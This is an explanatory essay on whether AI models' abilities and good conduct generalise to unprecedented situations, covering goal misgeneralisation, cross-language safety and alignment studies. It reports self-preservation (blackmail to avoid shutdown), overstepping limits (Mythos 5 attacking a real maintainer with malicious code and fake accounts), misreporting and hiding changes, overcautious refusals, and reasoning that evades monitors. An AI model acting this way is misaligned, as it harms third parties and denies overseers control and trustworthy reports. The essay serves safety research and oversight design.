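If neither ability nor conduct carries over, the agent may try to take money it has no right to and bungle the transfer. Such failures can be expensive, but staff will probably notice them. If only conduct carries over, the agent doesn't know what to do, so it says so and waits for a person. This is of limited use, and it is safe only if the agent recognises that the task is beyond its ability. If both carry over, the agent finds a lawful source of cash and asks for approval, which is the best outcome.

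The most dangerous case is one in which the agent's abilities hold but its good conduct does not. The agent might borrow against customers' deposits, hide this from its managers because they would stop it, and carry out every step successfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results, whereas incompetence leads only to accidents.

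A frequency ceiling on ability would therefore be partly reassuring. Suppose conduct fails in 5% of unprecedented situations, and ability carries over to 90% of them without a ceiling and 10% with one. If failures of conduct are independent of whether ability carries over, the ceiling cuts competent misconduct from 4.5% of these situations to 0.5%. But this assumes that a new situation calls for new skills, and often it doesn't. Moving money, writing emails and deleting files are common in training data, so a ceiling would do little to stop an agent from doing them in unprecedented circumstances where it shouldn't.

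Even if there is no ceiling on ability, we cannot infer conduct directly from that. Two models could both score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and respond differently to an order to shut down. Greater ability could still improve or worsen conduct indirectly. A model has to understand that an action would hurt somebody before it can avoid the action for that reason. On the other hand, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate estimate of what is valuable. A better model of the world makes the system less clumsy, but it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal if the estimate of value is biased.

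### Many rules fit the same training

Safety training can cover only a finite number of situations. Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as whether money is involved, are enough to describe any situation an agent might face. There are then 1,024 kinds of situation. If training covers 200 of them, about 10²⁴⁸ (2⁸²⁴) different rules fit every example and differ only in whether the agent should act or stop in the other 824.

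Most of the rules that fit a model's training examples are absurd, and training tends to favour simple rules. But several simple ones may remain. "Don't help to harm people", "refuse when a user asks for something that sounds harmful" and "do what an evaluator would approve of" lead to the same behaviour in almost every chat. They lead to different behaviour when an agent finds an opportunity to do harm that no user has mentioned, or when it believes that nobody will check.

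Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards in training, and the agent had apparently learned to go right. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) limits the term to systems that are capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes failures of ability.

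Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Similarly, in another experiment, models learned to use the number zero after it was added to fewer than 1% of their training problems. A few well-chosen examples can be enough. But the researchers knew they needed to vary the coin's position, whereas a developer preparing a model for unprecedented situations has no list of the features to vary.

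In CoinRun it was at least clear what the agent should have done. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a harder problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. People state goals using concepts, and a concept can break down when the world changes or when a system comes to understand the world better. Armstrong calls this model splintering. In his example, an AI receives rewards for images labelled "happy". All the smiling faces in its training images have "happy" written on them and all the others have "sad", so the AI does equally well whether it goes by the face or the word. Then it learns to change the text, and this new ability lets it create a case its training didn't cover, an unsmiling face marked "happy".

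An old concept may have one obvious successor in a new situation, or several. Temperature, for example, now has a precise meaning in physics as well as the older one of how hot something feels. Armstrong's group wants an AI to notice when two features that used to go together have separated, and to propose several interpretations of its goal. Armstrong says no theory shows that this must work or must fail, and considers it mainly a question for experiments. Human history has some encouraging precedents. For example, campaigners for women's votes extended the principle that all men are created equal well beyond what its authors intended. If a model ever made a conceptual invention of the kind Zahavy describes, it would also have to work out what its old instructions meant in the new terms.

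### Rare languages and unfamiliar settings

Comparing models' conduct across languages comes closest to testing whether good conduct depends on training frequency, because developers do most safety training in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages. Some model families were less safe in rarer languages, but 22 configurations failed most often in English. Models did answer less consistently in rarer languages, so a model might refuse a harmful request on one attempt and help with it on the next.

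*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that most models were slightly less safe outside English, even though the other languages tested (Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese) are all common. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that in four African languages, most models retained less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English, though a weak signal doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

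Rarity can also make a model too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a study of 12 South Asian languages, found that some models refused harmless requests in rarer scripts while others missed real harm. Judgements agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means that all 12 had to match, the figure is less alarming, because all 12 would match for only about 12% of requests even if each language independently gave the usual judgement 84% of the time.

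So conduct does vary with language, but rarity alone is a poor predictor of how it varies. These tests also change only the wording of otherwise familiar requests. Moving from chat to work with tools is a bigger change, with clearer evidence of a gap. In tests using fictional scenarios in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions to the training chats and varied the background instructions more, models improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. The good conduct the models had learned apparently depended partly on being in an ordinary chat.

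### Examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in situations closely resembling the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Another, very different set of examples consisted of chats in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model itself has nothing to gain by misbehaving. These chats produced the same improvement as 28 times as much text about test-like situations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of conduct. The explanations may not account for all of the improvement, because the quality of the answers also mattered a lot. The misconduct rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer as a final step to fit Anthropic's written principles,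 and 19% without that step.

Training on situations like the test can also hide a problem from developers who look only at the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same examples can teach different values. They gave two copies of a small model different documents to learn from. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other attributed it to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Testing the copies only on cheese would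 not have revealed this difference.

Li and colleagues then used this method to teach principles about when an AI should accept being replaced. They tested the models as email agents that learn another system may replace them and could respond harmfully. Training on documents explaining the principles, then on examples from simple chats, cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, cut it to 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, though, the second model's rate also fell close to zero, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

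Explaining the rules and adding more detailed ones both improved conduct, but explanations did more to prevent a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. This is good evidence that reasons generalize better than bare instructions, at least from simple chats to a fictional office. It is weaker evidence about situations nobody has imagined, because the researchers had to imagine every situation they tested. After the blackmail problem had largely disappeared, a follow-up study published by Anthropic still found new kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

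### A model that attacked what it said it shouldn't

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that Claude Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted.

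During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack to find out whether an honest mistake explained the model's conduct. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

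After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it did not act on that conclusion when it carried on with the task, and it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of those 25 runs.

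Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite view. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model. For example, it sometimes argued that its environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, even though that was the correct year.

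Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. People can also act against principles they sincerely hold when they are intent on a task. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, 63% of seminary students with time to spare stopped to help a man slumped in a doorway, but only 10% of those who were late for an appointment did.

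This case does not measure a frequency effect, because nobody has counted how often similar situations occurred in the model's training data, and hacking challenges may well have been common there. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Both explanations are plausible, but the institute lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to test them.

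*Self-CTRL* (2026) offers a possible remedy by training a model's stated principles and its behaviour to agree. Agreement also improved on requests that were not in the training data. This would help with a model whose stated principles are better than its behaviour, but a model could also become consistent by adopting worse principles. The improvement on individual requests also may not carry over to a task as different as hacking for hours.

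### Deployment, testing and oversight

Each of the four combinations calls for different precautions:

| What carries over to new situations | Deployment | Testing | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Familiar tasks only | Unusual cases should reveal most failures | Staff watch for visible mistakes |
| Conduct only | Wide use where delays are cheap | Check that the system recognises its limits | Enough people to answer requests for help |
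| Both | Wide use, including new situations | Keep sampling, since no test covers everything | Light checks, with people still setting the goals |
| Ability only | Narrow permissions, however good the results | High scores mislead, so test conduct separately | Independent approval before serious or irreversible actions |

A developer usually can't tell in advance which row applies, and the answer may differ between situations, so it is prudent to set an agent's permissions as if only ability will carry over and relax them as evidence accumulates. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes a similar approach, saying that the institute's own tests must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Filters can provide protection that doesn't depend on the model's conduct. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores only because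 filters blocked every harmful request before the model saw it. But filters may also fail to recognise new kinds of harm, and tight permissions make an agent less useful.

Testing conduct is harder than testing ability because a model may behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise that the challenge was a test of their conduct, which makes it unclear how much their conduct has improved. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

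Even if Opus 5.5 had suspected nothing, its clean record would cover only 300 runs. If the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1% of such situations, which could still mean thousands of incidents in a million tasks. The runs shared 100 scenarios, so the true uncertainty is larger. And no number of runs in familiar kinds of scenario can show that the model hasn't learned a rule that departs from good conduct in other kinds, just as no number of questions about cheese would have distinguished Li and colleagues' two models.

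Overseers can't rely on a model's explanations either. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checks actions against a list of permissions is less vulnerable to such reasoning. It can detect that an agent is creating accounts on a public website without determining whether a maintainer is real.

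The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions suggests another safeguard. Before any serious action, a separate copy of the model could answer whether the action would harm a real person, and software could block the action if it answered yes. This would have stopped many of the attacks in the replays. But it might not have stopped the original one, because the model usually answered correctly only after the researchers had added several facts to its summary. In a situation without precedent, people may not think to provide those facts.
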